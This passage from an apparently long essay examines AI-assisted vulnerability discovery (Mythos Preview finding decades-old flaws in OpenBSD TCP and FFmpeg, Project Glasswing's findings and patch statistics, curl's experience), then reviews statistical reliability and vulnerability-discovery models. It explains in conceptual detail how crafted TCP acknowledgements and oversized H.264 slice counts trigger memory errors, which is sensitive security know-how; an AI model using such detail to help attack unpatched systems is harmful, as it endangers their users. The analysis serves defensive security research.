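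The test at step 3 is important because language models can describe a flaw convincingly when there is none. A sanitizer can check for memory errors without relying on the model's judgement. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real bugs in Firefox. This reliability is one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors. A sanitizer cannot determine whether a program should have let a particular user open a particular file, because that depends on what the program's developers intended.

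By reading code, AI tools can also expose problems that ordinary tools miss. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that they detect when code contradicts its comments, misuses another library or departs from a protocol's specification. They can also check code for platforms on which curl's developers cannot run their other analysers. But he has not seen them report a new kind of vulnerability, only more examples of familiar kinds.

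### From new flaws to old ones

Early successes provided little evidence about how long flaws stay hidden. In 2024 Google's system Big Sleep found a memory error in the database SQLite, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, tested systems largely on flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and which therefore had no natural lifetime.

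Later searches found flaws in older code. The database blog The Build describes three memory errors in PostgreSQL and its extensions, the most prominent dating from about 2005. An AI tool called Xint Code found two of the three, and its makers entered them in a contest in December 2025. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier, February 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in heavily fuzzed projects.

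Several companies were searching the same programs by then. Before Mythos Preview was used on curl, the project had used tools from AISLE and ZeroPath, as well as OpenAI's Codex Security. According to Stenberg, these led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that AISLE also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Microsoft has its own search system, called MDASH.

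### The OpenBSD crash: two harmless oversights

Mythos Preview found a flaw in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. TCP is the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data complete and in order.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. Originally, the receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken stretch from the beginning, so one lost packet could force the sender to resend everything after it. An extension called selective acknowledgement, proposed in 1996, lets the receiver also acknowledge data that arrives after a gap. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

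The sender keeps a list of gaps in the bytes the receiver has acknowledged. If the receiver has acknowledged bytes 1–10 and 15–20, the list contains one gap, bytes 11–14. When another acknowledgement arrives, the code shortens any gaps it partly covers and deletes any it fully covers. If the newly acknowledged bytes start beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, the code also adds a new gap to the end of the list.

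The first oversight was that the code checked the end of an acknowledged range of bytes but not its start. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second was that the code for adding a gap assumed the list still had an entry to attach it to. That assumption fails if the same acknowledgement has just deleted the only gap. But for this to happen, the acknowledged stretch must start at or before the gap and also after the highest acknowledged byte. This seems impossible, because the gap comes before that byte.

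It is possible because TCP's 32-bit sequence numbers wrap round to zero. To compare two of them, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative when read as a signed number. The sign shows which direction is shorter round the circle of possible values. This works as long as the two numbers are close together, as they always are in normal traffic.

A circle of only 16 numbers, from 0 to 15, shows how it can fail. Suppose the only gap starts at 4, the highest acknowledged byte is 6, and a new acknowledgement claims to start at 13:

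| Comparison | Steps forward to 13 | Steps back to 13 | The code's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6, the highest acknowledged byte | 7 | 9 | 13 comes after 6 |
| From 4, the start of the gap | 9 | 7 | 13 comes before 4 |

The code therefore deletes the gap and then tries to attach a new one to it. It writes through a pointer that no longer points to anything, and the machine crashes. Anyone able to open a TCP connection to the machine could crash it this way.

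Checking either the start of the stretch or whether the list was empty would have prevented the crash. A reviewer who noticed only one missing check could reasonably have thought the omission was harmless.

Random testing was unlikely to find the combination. If the start of the gap and the highest acknowledged byte are 1,000 bytes apart, only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions. A random number would work about once in 4.3 million tries, even if the rest of the message were right. Properly working computers do not send such acknowledgements, so this case hardly ever arose in 27 years of normal traffic.

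### The FFmpeg flaw: an old assumption in rearranged code

FFmpeg's flaw was in its code for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the edge of a block, FFmpeg can use pixels from the neighbouring block only if both blocks belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table of the slice number for each position in the frame.

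Each entry has 16 bits, so the highest number it can hold is 65,535. FFmpeg used that number to mean that no slice owned the position, so a position owned by slice number 65,535 would look as if it had no owner.

FFmpeg counted slices with a 32-bit number and set no upper limit, so a frame could have 65,536 slices, numbered 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg processed a block in slice 65,535 at the edge of such a frame, it compared the slice's number with the table entry for a neighbour that did not exist. The two matched, so it treated the neighbour as real and wrote outside its memory buffer.

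The mistaken use of 65,535 dates from 2003, when a commit added H.264 to FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues say it became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. The mistake was therefore 23 years old when Mythos Preview found it, and the vulnerability was 16. As with Shellshock, an old assumption became dangerous because something around it changed, but in FFmpeg that change was in the project's own history, where a reviewer could have found it.

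Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so users were unlikely to trigger the flaw. Coverage feedback would also do little to guide a fuzzer toward it, because the program may run the same code for 5,000 slices as for five.

Carlini and colleagues can know only that nobody had reported the flaw, although they write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. They do not consider it critical, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place and would be hard to exploit.

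### What a search costs

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD found the TCP flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities.

If "several dozen" means at least 24, the OpenBSD search cost less than about $830 per finding. That is cheap compared with paying one person for the year or more it would take to read a library the size of OpenSSL. But the figures appear to cover only the use of the model, not the work of checking and reporting the findings and repairing the code. Most findings are now held up at those later stages.

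Searches may not always need the most powerful model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie report that AISLE used smaller, cheaper public models to reproduce many of the examples Anthropic had already published. AISLE therefore knew there was something to find, as Böck did when he looked for Heartbleed.

### Project Glasswing: from candidates to repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results for those projects as of 22 May:

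| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed candidates confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, and Anthropic did a little itself. All 1,752 assessed candidates came from the 6,202 that the model rated serious, so the 90.6 per cent figure does not cover the other 16,817, which the model rated medium or low.

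Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4 per cent to estimate that the search had found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The estimate holds only if the 1,752 were typical of the rest. If the firms started with the most convincing or most alarming reports, the true number is probably lower.

Anthropic also publishes a dashboard and a ledger of its findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the report and patch totals from the dashboard's launch, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

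| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models. By then, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 valid. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

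Nearly nine in ten reported findings had no known patch. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes that developers didn't announce. Maintainers were also short of time, and some had asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found the small number of patches so odd that he suspected a problem with the data. Overload seems enough to explain much of the shortfall, since maintainers complained of it.

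Mozilla repaired far more at once. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Mozilla pays developers to work on Firefox, while many of the open-source projects depend on volunteers. In a post reproduced in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla said it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model could not. This is strong praise from a team that had to check the findings and fix the flaws, but it does not cover flaws that neither people nor the model can find.

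### Withdrawn findings

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger about five months into the project. Of its 2,736 entries, 202 were marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. He questioned Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4 per cent of reviewed findings were valid, because more entries had been withdrawn than fixed.

The number of withdrawals is an unreliable measure of how many findings were wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that an entry counts as withdrawn if Anthropic retracted the finding, if the problem was already known, or if someone edited the details and the finding received a new entry. Only a retraction suggests that the finding was wrong, and Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason.

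Anthropic counts a finding as "valid" even if it duplicates a known problem or maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed only 202. The total number of findings reported to maintainers needed correcting too. It fell between October and November, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many duplicated its other findings.

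### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

On 6 May 2026, Stenberg received a report on a Mythos Preview search of curl. The search covered about 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

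The report mentioned other possible bugs, for a total of about twenty. Stenberg found very few false alarms among them. None of the findings was a memory error, so AddressSanitizer could not have shown whether the five were vulnerabilities, and people who knew how curl was supposed to behave had to decide.

Curl's developers began fixing the problems they agreed were bugs, and Stenberg says the report is making curl better. He also considers AI tools significantly better than any traditional code analyser at finding security flaws.

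Curl's results are compatible with the high rates that the security firms report, because the rate depends on which findings count as correct. Most of the roughly twenty findings were real bugs, but only one was a vulnerability. The firms' definition falls between these two standards, because it can include a vulnerability that the maintainers consider outside the program's security limits. The number of vulnerabilities matters more to a maintainer deciding which reports need urgent attention.

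Schneier and Lie complained in April that Anthropic had not said how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. The later figures provide only part of this information, because people had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates by November, and Anthropic gives priority to those it considers serious.

Maintainers also rate the findings as less severe than the model does. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. The outside firms seem to agree with the model, since they gave exactly the same rating to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings on the ledger.

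That agreement probably makes the model look better than it is. It covers only findings on the ledger, and the firms' judgement partly determines which ones are included. As of May, the firms had confirmed a high or critical rating for only 69 per cent of the valid findings that the model had rated that way. Even among findings on the ledger, they lowered 132 of the model's 302 critical ratings. Maintainers usually know more than the model about how people run their program, so where the two disagree, the maintainers' rating is the better guide to the danger for users.

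Not all of the flaws are trivial, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports another of Garrity's counts, from the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, or 1.3 per cent, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall.

### How many flaws remain?

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg cases show that code can still contain a flaw after decades of use, review and testing, but not how many such flaws are left. If a search finds 50 flaws, the program may have had 55 or 5,000 in total.

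Curl is an example of how much a single search can miss. The model found one vulnerability there in May, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. This was reasonable, since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, although he noted that those tools had more easy bugs to find.

But curl had many more vulnerabilities than the short list contained. Others began looking, according to SecurityWeek, and the June release fixed 18, apparently including the one from the May search. The next release fixed nine more. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg then announced another 22 for October, including one of high severity, a level that only two curl vulnerabilities had reached since 2021. That makes 48 besides the one the model found. A few may have entered the code after the May search, but most were probably already there, since only several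 months had passed and curl's vulnerabilities typically last for years.

The number of flaws found also depends on the model used. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 and another older model each caused between 250 and 275 crashes, while Mythos Preview caused about 600. Every model searched the same projects, so the projects don't explain the difference. The results so far don't show whether a better model would find more flaws or whether few are left.

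The flaws that AI systems find are also not a representative sample. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, by the security company Securin, compared 186 of them with more than 40,000 CVEs from 2026 and found that the AI-discovered flaws were heavily concentrated in memory corruption. Securin takes this as a sign that AI is changing what gets found. Part of the pattern must come from what people chose to search for, because Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors.

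### Do old finds mean that flaws now last less long?

No one seems to have published an age distribution for flaws found by AI yet. Carlini and colleagues say that many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old, but they give exact ages only for a few striking examples. Those examples are probably older than the rest, because a 27-year-old flaw is more newsworthy than a recent one.

Even a complete list of the flaws' ages would be hard to interpret at first. Suppose a project gains ten flaws a year that no existing method can find. After 20 years it has 200 of them, with an average age of ten years. The developers then start scanning once a year with a new tool, and each scan finds half of the flaws present.

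| Yearly scan | Flaws found | Average age when found |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 10.0 years |
| 2nd | 55 | 10.0 years |
| 3rd | 33 | 9.4 years |
| 5th | 16 | 6.3 years |
| 10th | 10 | 1.8 years |

A flaw that enters the code after the first scan lasts only a year and a half on average. Yet the average age of the flaws found stays at about ten years for the first two scans, because the tool is still finding the old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected a similar delay with fuzzing. The old age of the flaws found in 2026 is therefore compatible with much shorter lifetimes for new flaws, but it is not evidence of them. The flaws found would be just as old if the developers had scanned the code once and never used the tool again.

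Researchers can learn whether lifetimes are falling only by following flaws introduced after regular AI searches began, which will take years. Some projects have already started to catch mistakes earlier. Curl's developers use AI tools to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says the tools regularly find problems, which the developers then fix. A bug caught this way never enters the code, so it will not appear in any study of lifetimes.

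How long people take to handle reports also affects the dates. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because the constant flow had left them little time for anything else. Anyone who found a flaw in curl that month had to wait until August to report it. Anthropic's backlog causes longer delays, and Garrity found 18 cases where developers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

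Anthropic's ledger could eventually help researchers measure how long a flaw stayed hidden before the model found it and how long it remained afterwards. The ledger gives the discovery date of each finding Anthropic has reported, a date that owners of vulnerability stockpiles keep secret. For findings whose full details Anthropic has released, it also identifies the program version and the flaw's location in the code, which researchers could use to look for the commit that introduced the flaw.

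## Statistical models of how defects are found

Some researchers use the pace of past discoveries to estimate how many defects a program still has. How well this works depends on how much the defects differ in rarity. Some of the best evidence on these differences comes from IBM.

### Defects that cause one failure in 5,000 years

E. N. Adams of IBM published *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* in 1984. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that Adams, unlike most researchers, had a record of how much customers used the software, because IBM charged them by machine usage. Adams could therefore estimate how often each defect caused a failure.

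*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises a study which found that the failure rates of individual defects varied enormously in every major IBM product. In stable products, the most troublesome defects each caused a failure about every 18 months, and the rarest less than once in 5,000 years. More than half caused failures over 1,500 years apart. A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a 5,000-year defect, but 10,000 machines would together have about two failures a year from it.

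An invented program with 100 defects shows what such a spread means for repairs:

| Time between failures, per defect | Defects | Failures per year from all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 1.00 |
| 20 years | 8 | 0.40 |
| 200 years | 30 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 years | 60 | 0.03 |
| Total | 100 | 1.58 |

Testers tend to find the common defects first. After the first ten repairs, the program still has 90 defects but fails only once in five and a half years. Those ten repairs prevent 1.4 failures a year, while the next 30 prevent 0.15. Repairing only the 60 rarest defects would lower the original failure rate by 2 per cent. The defects in Adams's data were just as uneven in how often they caused failures. Mills and colleagues say that IBM could have removed more than 60 per cent of a product's defects and lowered its failure rate by less than 3 per cent.

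Adams concluded that, once software had been in use for long enough, a typical customer should install most repairs only after running into the problem, since a repair can introduce new mistakes. This advice is sensible for accidental failures but dangerous for vulnerabilities. An attacker who knows about a defect that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of normal use can trigger it the same day.

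### Three reliability growth models

A reliability growth model is a formula for how failures become rarer as programmers repair defects. Engineers fit it to the failures seen in testing and use it to forecast later ones. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes how the computer maker Tandem used such models to estimate how many defects remained in a release and help judge whether it was ready to ship.

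*Software Reliability Theory* defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. A reliability forecast based on testing therefore holds for customers only if the tests resemble their operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions in actual use.

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with *N* defects, that each has the same chance *φ* of causing a failure in any hour, and that programmers repair each one immediately without making new mistakes. Before failure number *i*, the program has *N* − *i* + 1 defects, so its failure rate is

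*λ*ᵢ = *φ*(*N* − *i* + 1)

With ten defects and *φ* = 0.01, the first failure occurs after ten hours on average, and the last occurs an average of 100 hours after the ninth.

Goel and Okumoto (1979) made similar assumptions but treated the initial number of defects as random. In their model, the expected number found by time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the expected total number of defects and *b* is the rate at which people find each remaining defect. The curve rises quickly and levels off at *a*. It follows from an exponential distribution of defect lifetimes with a mean of 1/*b*.

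Both models treat all defects as equally easy to find, which Adams's data contradict. In the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto (1984), early repairs lower the failure rate more than later ones do:

*m*(*t*) = (1/*θ*) ln(1 + *λ*₀*θt*)

The initial failure rate is *λ*₀, and each repair lowers the current rate by the same percentage, which depends on *θ*. The expected cumulative number of failures grows without limit over time, so the model does not assume a fixed total number of defects.

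### Estimating what is left

Suppose testers find these numbers of new defects in 12 successive weeks: 11, 13, 10, 12, 7, 8, 6, 7, 4, 5, 5 and 3. Engineers would normally fit the Goel–Okumoto curve to all the weekly counts by computer, but comparing the two halves of the period gives a simple estimate. If testers found *n*₁ defects in the first half and *n*₂ in the second, the estimated total is

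*a* = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

After 12 weeks, *n*₁ is 61 and *n*₂ is 30, so *a* is 61²/31, or 120. The testers have found 91 defects, which leaves 29. The ratio of the halves also gives *b*, which is ln(61/30)/6, or about 0.12 a week. The same calculation at earlier dates gives very different answers:

| End of week | First half | Second half | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
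| 4 | 24 | 22 | 288 | 242 |
| 6 | 34 | 27 | 165 | 104 |
| 8 | 46 | 28 | 118 | 44 |
| 10 | 53 | 30 | 122 | 39 |
| 12 | 61 | 30 | 120 | 29 |

The week-4 estimate depends on a difference of two defects between the halves. If the testers had found one of the week-3 defects a week earlier, the halves would have been 25 and 21, and the estimate of remaining defects would have dropped from 242 to 110. If they had found one of the week-2 defects a week later, the halves would have been equal and the formula would have given no finite total. The estimate becomes steadier once discoveries have clearly slowed, but by then the testers have found most of the defects that the model can account for. Even at week 12, the ordinary margin of error is about 35 either way, so there could be almost no defects left or about 60.

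That margin assumes the Goel–Okumoto model is right. A logarithmic curve can also pass through 61 defects at week 6 and 91 at week 12. The two curves differ by at most three defects during the first 12 weeks, so no team could choose between them from these data. Over the following 40 weeks, however, the Goel–Okumoto curve predicts 29 more defects and the logarithmic curve predicts 78.

### Why the failure rate often falls as 1/*t*

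A program with defects of many different rarities improves more slowly than the Goel–Okumoto curve implies. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain this by considering each defect separately. If defect *i* causes a failure in a fraction *E*ᵢ of random tests, its chance of surviving *t* tests is about e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). The expected failure rate of the whole program is then

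*E*(*t*) = Σ *E*ᵢ e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*)

After 10,000 tests, most of the remaining failures come from defects that affect roughly one test in 10,000. A defect that affects one test in 100 is almost certainly gone by then, while one that affects one test in 100 million is almost certainly still there but rarely causes a failure.

If every repair works, the expected failure rate can only fall, so it cannot be higher now than its average so far. That average is the expected number of defects found divided by *t*.

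Brady and colleagues argue that in a large system the rate stays close to *k*/*t* over a wide range of *t*, where *k* is a constant. This requires roughly equal numbers of defects in each tenfold band of rarity. If all the defects were equally rare, the rate would fall exponentially instead.

The invented fuzzing target with six bugs has such a spread, since one input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 10,000 the second, and so on. If its developers fix each bug as soon as the fuzzer finds it, the chance that the next input causes a failure is about 1 in 21,000 after 10,000 inputs, 1 in 210,000 after 100,000, and 1 in 2.1 million after a million. Making the program ten times more reliable takes ten times as much testing in total, so a team that has tested for one year would need another nine years at the same pace.

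Adams's measurements fit this explanation fairly well. Brady and colleagues find that his rarer defects were spread about evenly across the bands. Among the more common ones, the number of defects roughly tripled with each tenfold increase in rarity. The logarithmic model leads to the same law, because its failure rate approaches 1/(*θt*) after long testing.

Vulnerability records show a similar mixture. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* plots how long 2,860 CVEs survived in released versions of the Linux kernel. The curve falls steeply for the first 1,000 days and then more slowly for over 16 years, which suggests that some flaws are much harder to find than others. However, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that a single exponential described their pooled lifetimes well.

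Under the 1/*t* law, rarely used code can cause as many failures as code that runs constantly. A component that runs in one test out of 100 gets a hundredth of the testing, so it is about 100 times more likely to fail each time it runs. But it also runs only a hundredth as often, so the two effects cancel out.

The constant *k* also depends on how people test. Brady and colleagues, one of whom ran a software company, report from experience that a debugging team soon reaches the point where further testing finds little. Another tester who then takes over the program often finds several important bugs quickly. Brady and colleagues suggest having different testers work in parallel, so that each finds bugs more often. In fuzzing, adding a new driver after years of running the old ones has a similar effect.

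### When people search on purpose

In a model of accidental failures, *t* usually stands for the amount of testing or use, and common inputs expose defects more often than rare ones. Attackers and security researchers look for the rare inputs, and their effort can change abruptly, for instance when a flaw makes the news or someone offers a reward. Published dates show when people found vulnerabilities, but not how many hours they spent looking.

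Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed a model in 2005 that allows for growing attention. If Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far and *B* is the total, the rate of discovery is

dΩ/d*t* = *A*Ω(*B* − Ω)

The factor *B* − Ω represents the shrinking supply, as in the older models. The factor Ω makes discovery speed up as the product becomes popular and searchers learn how it works, and *A* is a constant. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

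Ω(*t*) = *B* / (*BC*e^(−*ABt*) + 1)

where *C* depends on the starting point. Discoveries are slow at first, fastest when people have found half the vulnerabilities, and then rare again. Before the halfway point, the data contain little information about *B*, so the model is least useful when a product is new.

The model also assumes that attention grows in step with past discoveries. Attention to OpenSSL instead jumped after Heartbleed, when the publicity brought the project much more help, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Someone who saw only the discovery dates might think the code had suddenly become worse.

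Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes become rarer as the easy vulnerabilities run out. They examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for Apache's web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, which runs Java web applications. In Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more flaws may have required more people. Either way, the number of fixes alone is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities remain.

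Ordinary defect counts have the same problem. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. One explanation is that testers had tested those modules thoroughly and the others very little. Fenton and Neil could not check this because nobody had recorded the testing effort.

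Massacci and Nguyen (2014) compared the main vulnerability discovery models on data from popular web browsers. A straight line gave the best combination of fit and prediction for the first six to twelve months after a release, and S-shaped models did better after that. Because a straight line has no upper limit, the first months of data gave little basis for estimating how many vulnerabilities a browser contained.

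### Does searching use vulnerabilities up?

If people keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the same code, the number left should eventually shrink. Rescorla looked for signs of this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* because he doubted that publishing flaws was worth the harm it causes.

Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against everyone who has not yet installed the fix. If the finder stays silent, this happens only if someone else finds the flaw too. In the worst case, that person is an attacker who uses it secretly before it becomes public. Let *p* be the chance of such a rediscovery, *C*ₛ the damage from the secret attacks and *C*ₚ the damage from attacks after publication. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

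*p*(*C*ₛ + *C*ₚ) > *C*ₚ

*p* must be above 91 per cent if the secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as the public ones, and above 50 per cent if they would do equal damage.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order. Under that assumption, they are likely to rediscover a vulnerability only if the supply is limited, in which case the rate of discovery should fall as they work through it. He looked for this decline in a May 2003 copy of ICAT, a public vulnerability database. He found no reliable decline in any of the four operating-system releases he followed, which were Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 had a clear decline in the rate of discovery.

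Rescorla concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery. That is fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was not shrinking. Seven of his eight straight-line fits slope downwards, and some samples were small, with only 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD. But the slopes are weak evidence of a decline, because he had less time to observe the newest flaws and searchers may have lost interest in old programs.

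When he pooled the data despite these biases, he reported a half-life of about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. The exponential curve he fitted implies 2.8 years. He regarded even this slow decline as a best case for people who search for vulnerabilities.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They studied the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, and used its code history to date each flaw. Their data covered 140 vulnerabilities reported in the seven and a half years after the release of version 2.3 in May 1998. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) were already in version 2.3. Since 61 per cent of the lines in the last version they studied were also unchanged since version 2.3, this does not show that the old code was especially bad.

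People reported 58 of the original vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one fewer than the full list.) A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This result replaced Ozment's earlier finding of a faster decline, which was based on less data and appeared in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

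Even so, the decline was slow. People took 2.6 years to report half of the original vulnerabilities found during the study. Ozment and Schechter call this a minimum for the median lifetime because it leaves out flaws still undiscovered when the study ended. It also counts from the release of version 2.3, although some of the flaws must have entered the code earlier.

Of the seven growth models tested, only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably well. The exponential models failed. One success in seven attempts could be partly luck, but a logarithmic curve would be expected if some flaws are much rarer than others. According to the model, the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42.

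Ozment and Schechter also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. This percentage is hard to interpret because the logarithmic curve has no upper limit. Extending the curve by another seven and a half years gives about 50 more reports, and it keeps rising after that. The fall in the rate of reports is much better evidence than the estimate of how many flaws remained.

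The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In OpenBSD, the decline became statistically significant only after six years. Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, so he could easily have missed a similar decline. He had nearly seven years for the other two systems, so the lack of a clear decline in those is stronger evidence for his view.

Neither study measured search effort, so the decline in OpenBSD could mean that people searched less. Reports of newer flaws provide a rough check. During the first seven of the 15 versions, people reported 55 original vulnerabilities and 18 newer ones. During the last seven, they reported 29 original and 31 newer ones, so interest in OpenBSD had not simply collapsed. The check is imperfect because there was more new code to search by then, and searchers may have preferred it. On balance, though, the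 figures suggest that the old code had fewer findable flaws left.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, ending in 2020, and added nine years of Firefox. They conclude that both programs became less vulnerable over time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. A project can therefore fix its old flaws while adding new ones at about the same rate as before.

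One set of searchers can be running out of flaws to find while many remain that another set may find. The OpenBSD TCP flaw that Mythos Preview found dates from 1998, so it went unreported throughout both studies. Discoveries in curl jumped in 2026 as more people searched its code with AI models, and no one could have predicted this from the dates of earlier discoveries.

In the Goel–Okumoto model, AI tools could cause such a jump in two ways. If they only search faster, they raise *b*, and people find the same flaws sooner. If they also find flaws that earlier methods could not, they raise *a*, and any earlier estimate of the total was too low. Both changes make discoveries more frequent at first, so the increase alone does not show which has happened. Reports should soon fall below their old level if the tools are only faster, but could stay high for years if the tools also find new flaws.

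AI tools may also weaken Rescorla's argument for keeping bugs secret. In a mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. Simon's objection is stronger now that many people search with similar AI models.

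## How much a period without reported problems can show

Growth models need a record of failures, but often a program has run for months or years without a reported problem. How much this shows depends on how likely a faulty program would be to run that long without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

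(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* = −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100 after 300 trials without a failure, and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. The rule also works for time. After *t* hours without a failure, the limit is 3/*t* failures per hour.

A 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate means that a program with a higher rate would have failed in at least 95 out of 100 such tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. That probability also depends on what one believed about the program's quality before the test.

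### Why tests cannot show extreme reliability

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean test should lead someone to expect. They assume a constant failure rate *λ* and, to represent ignorance, treat every possible rate as equally plausible beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the belief about *λ* has the density *t*₀e^(−*λt*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), averaged over that belief:

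*R*(*t*) = ∫ e^(−*λt*) *t*₀e^(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Its chance is 91 per cent for another 100 hours and 0.1 per cent for another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, so they also try more favourable ones. Suppose an assessor wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the assessor must give it a 45.8 per cent chance of doing so before the test begins. Passing the test adds about four percentage points, so most of the confidence has to come from other sources.

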